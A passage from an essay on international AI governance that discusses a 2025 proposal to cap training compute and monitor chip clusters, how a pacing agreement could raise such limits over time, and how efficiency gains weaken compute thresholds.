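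The most detailed proposals avoid the baseline problem by limiting the size of training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the US and China that would halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using existing, safe AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require countries to declare and monitor any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

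A rough calculation shows why the cluster limit is so low. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, so 16 of them can do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ and would need about five years to reach a total of 10²⁴. Someone who wanted to break the limit quickly would need many more chips, which are easier to find because someone has to buy them and they need a lot of power and cooling.

This proposal is for a halt, and its compute limit is well below what was used to train the leading models of 2023. But a pacing agreement could use the same approach with a higher limit that rises on agreed dates. For example, it could ban any training run above 10²⁷ calculations before July 2027. Inspectors would then only have to establish whether such a run took place, not what any lab had planned.

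The main weakness of compute limits is that better methods let labs do more with the same compute. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their proposed limits would be enough if countries adopted them immediately, but warned that advances in AI could make them less effective. An agreement that lasted several years would have to lower its limits as training became more efficient, or raise them more slowly than planned. Its members would therefore have to measure that efficiency, which depends on the research that labs are most reluctant to share.
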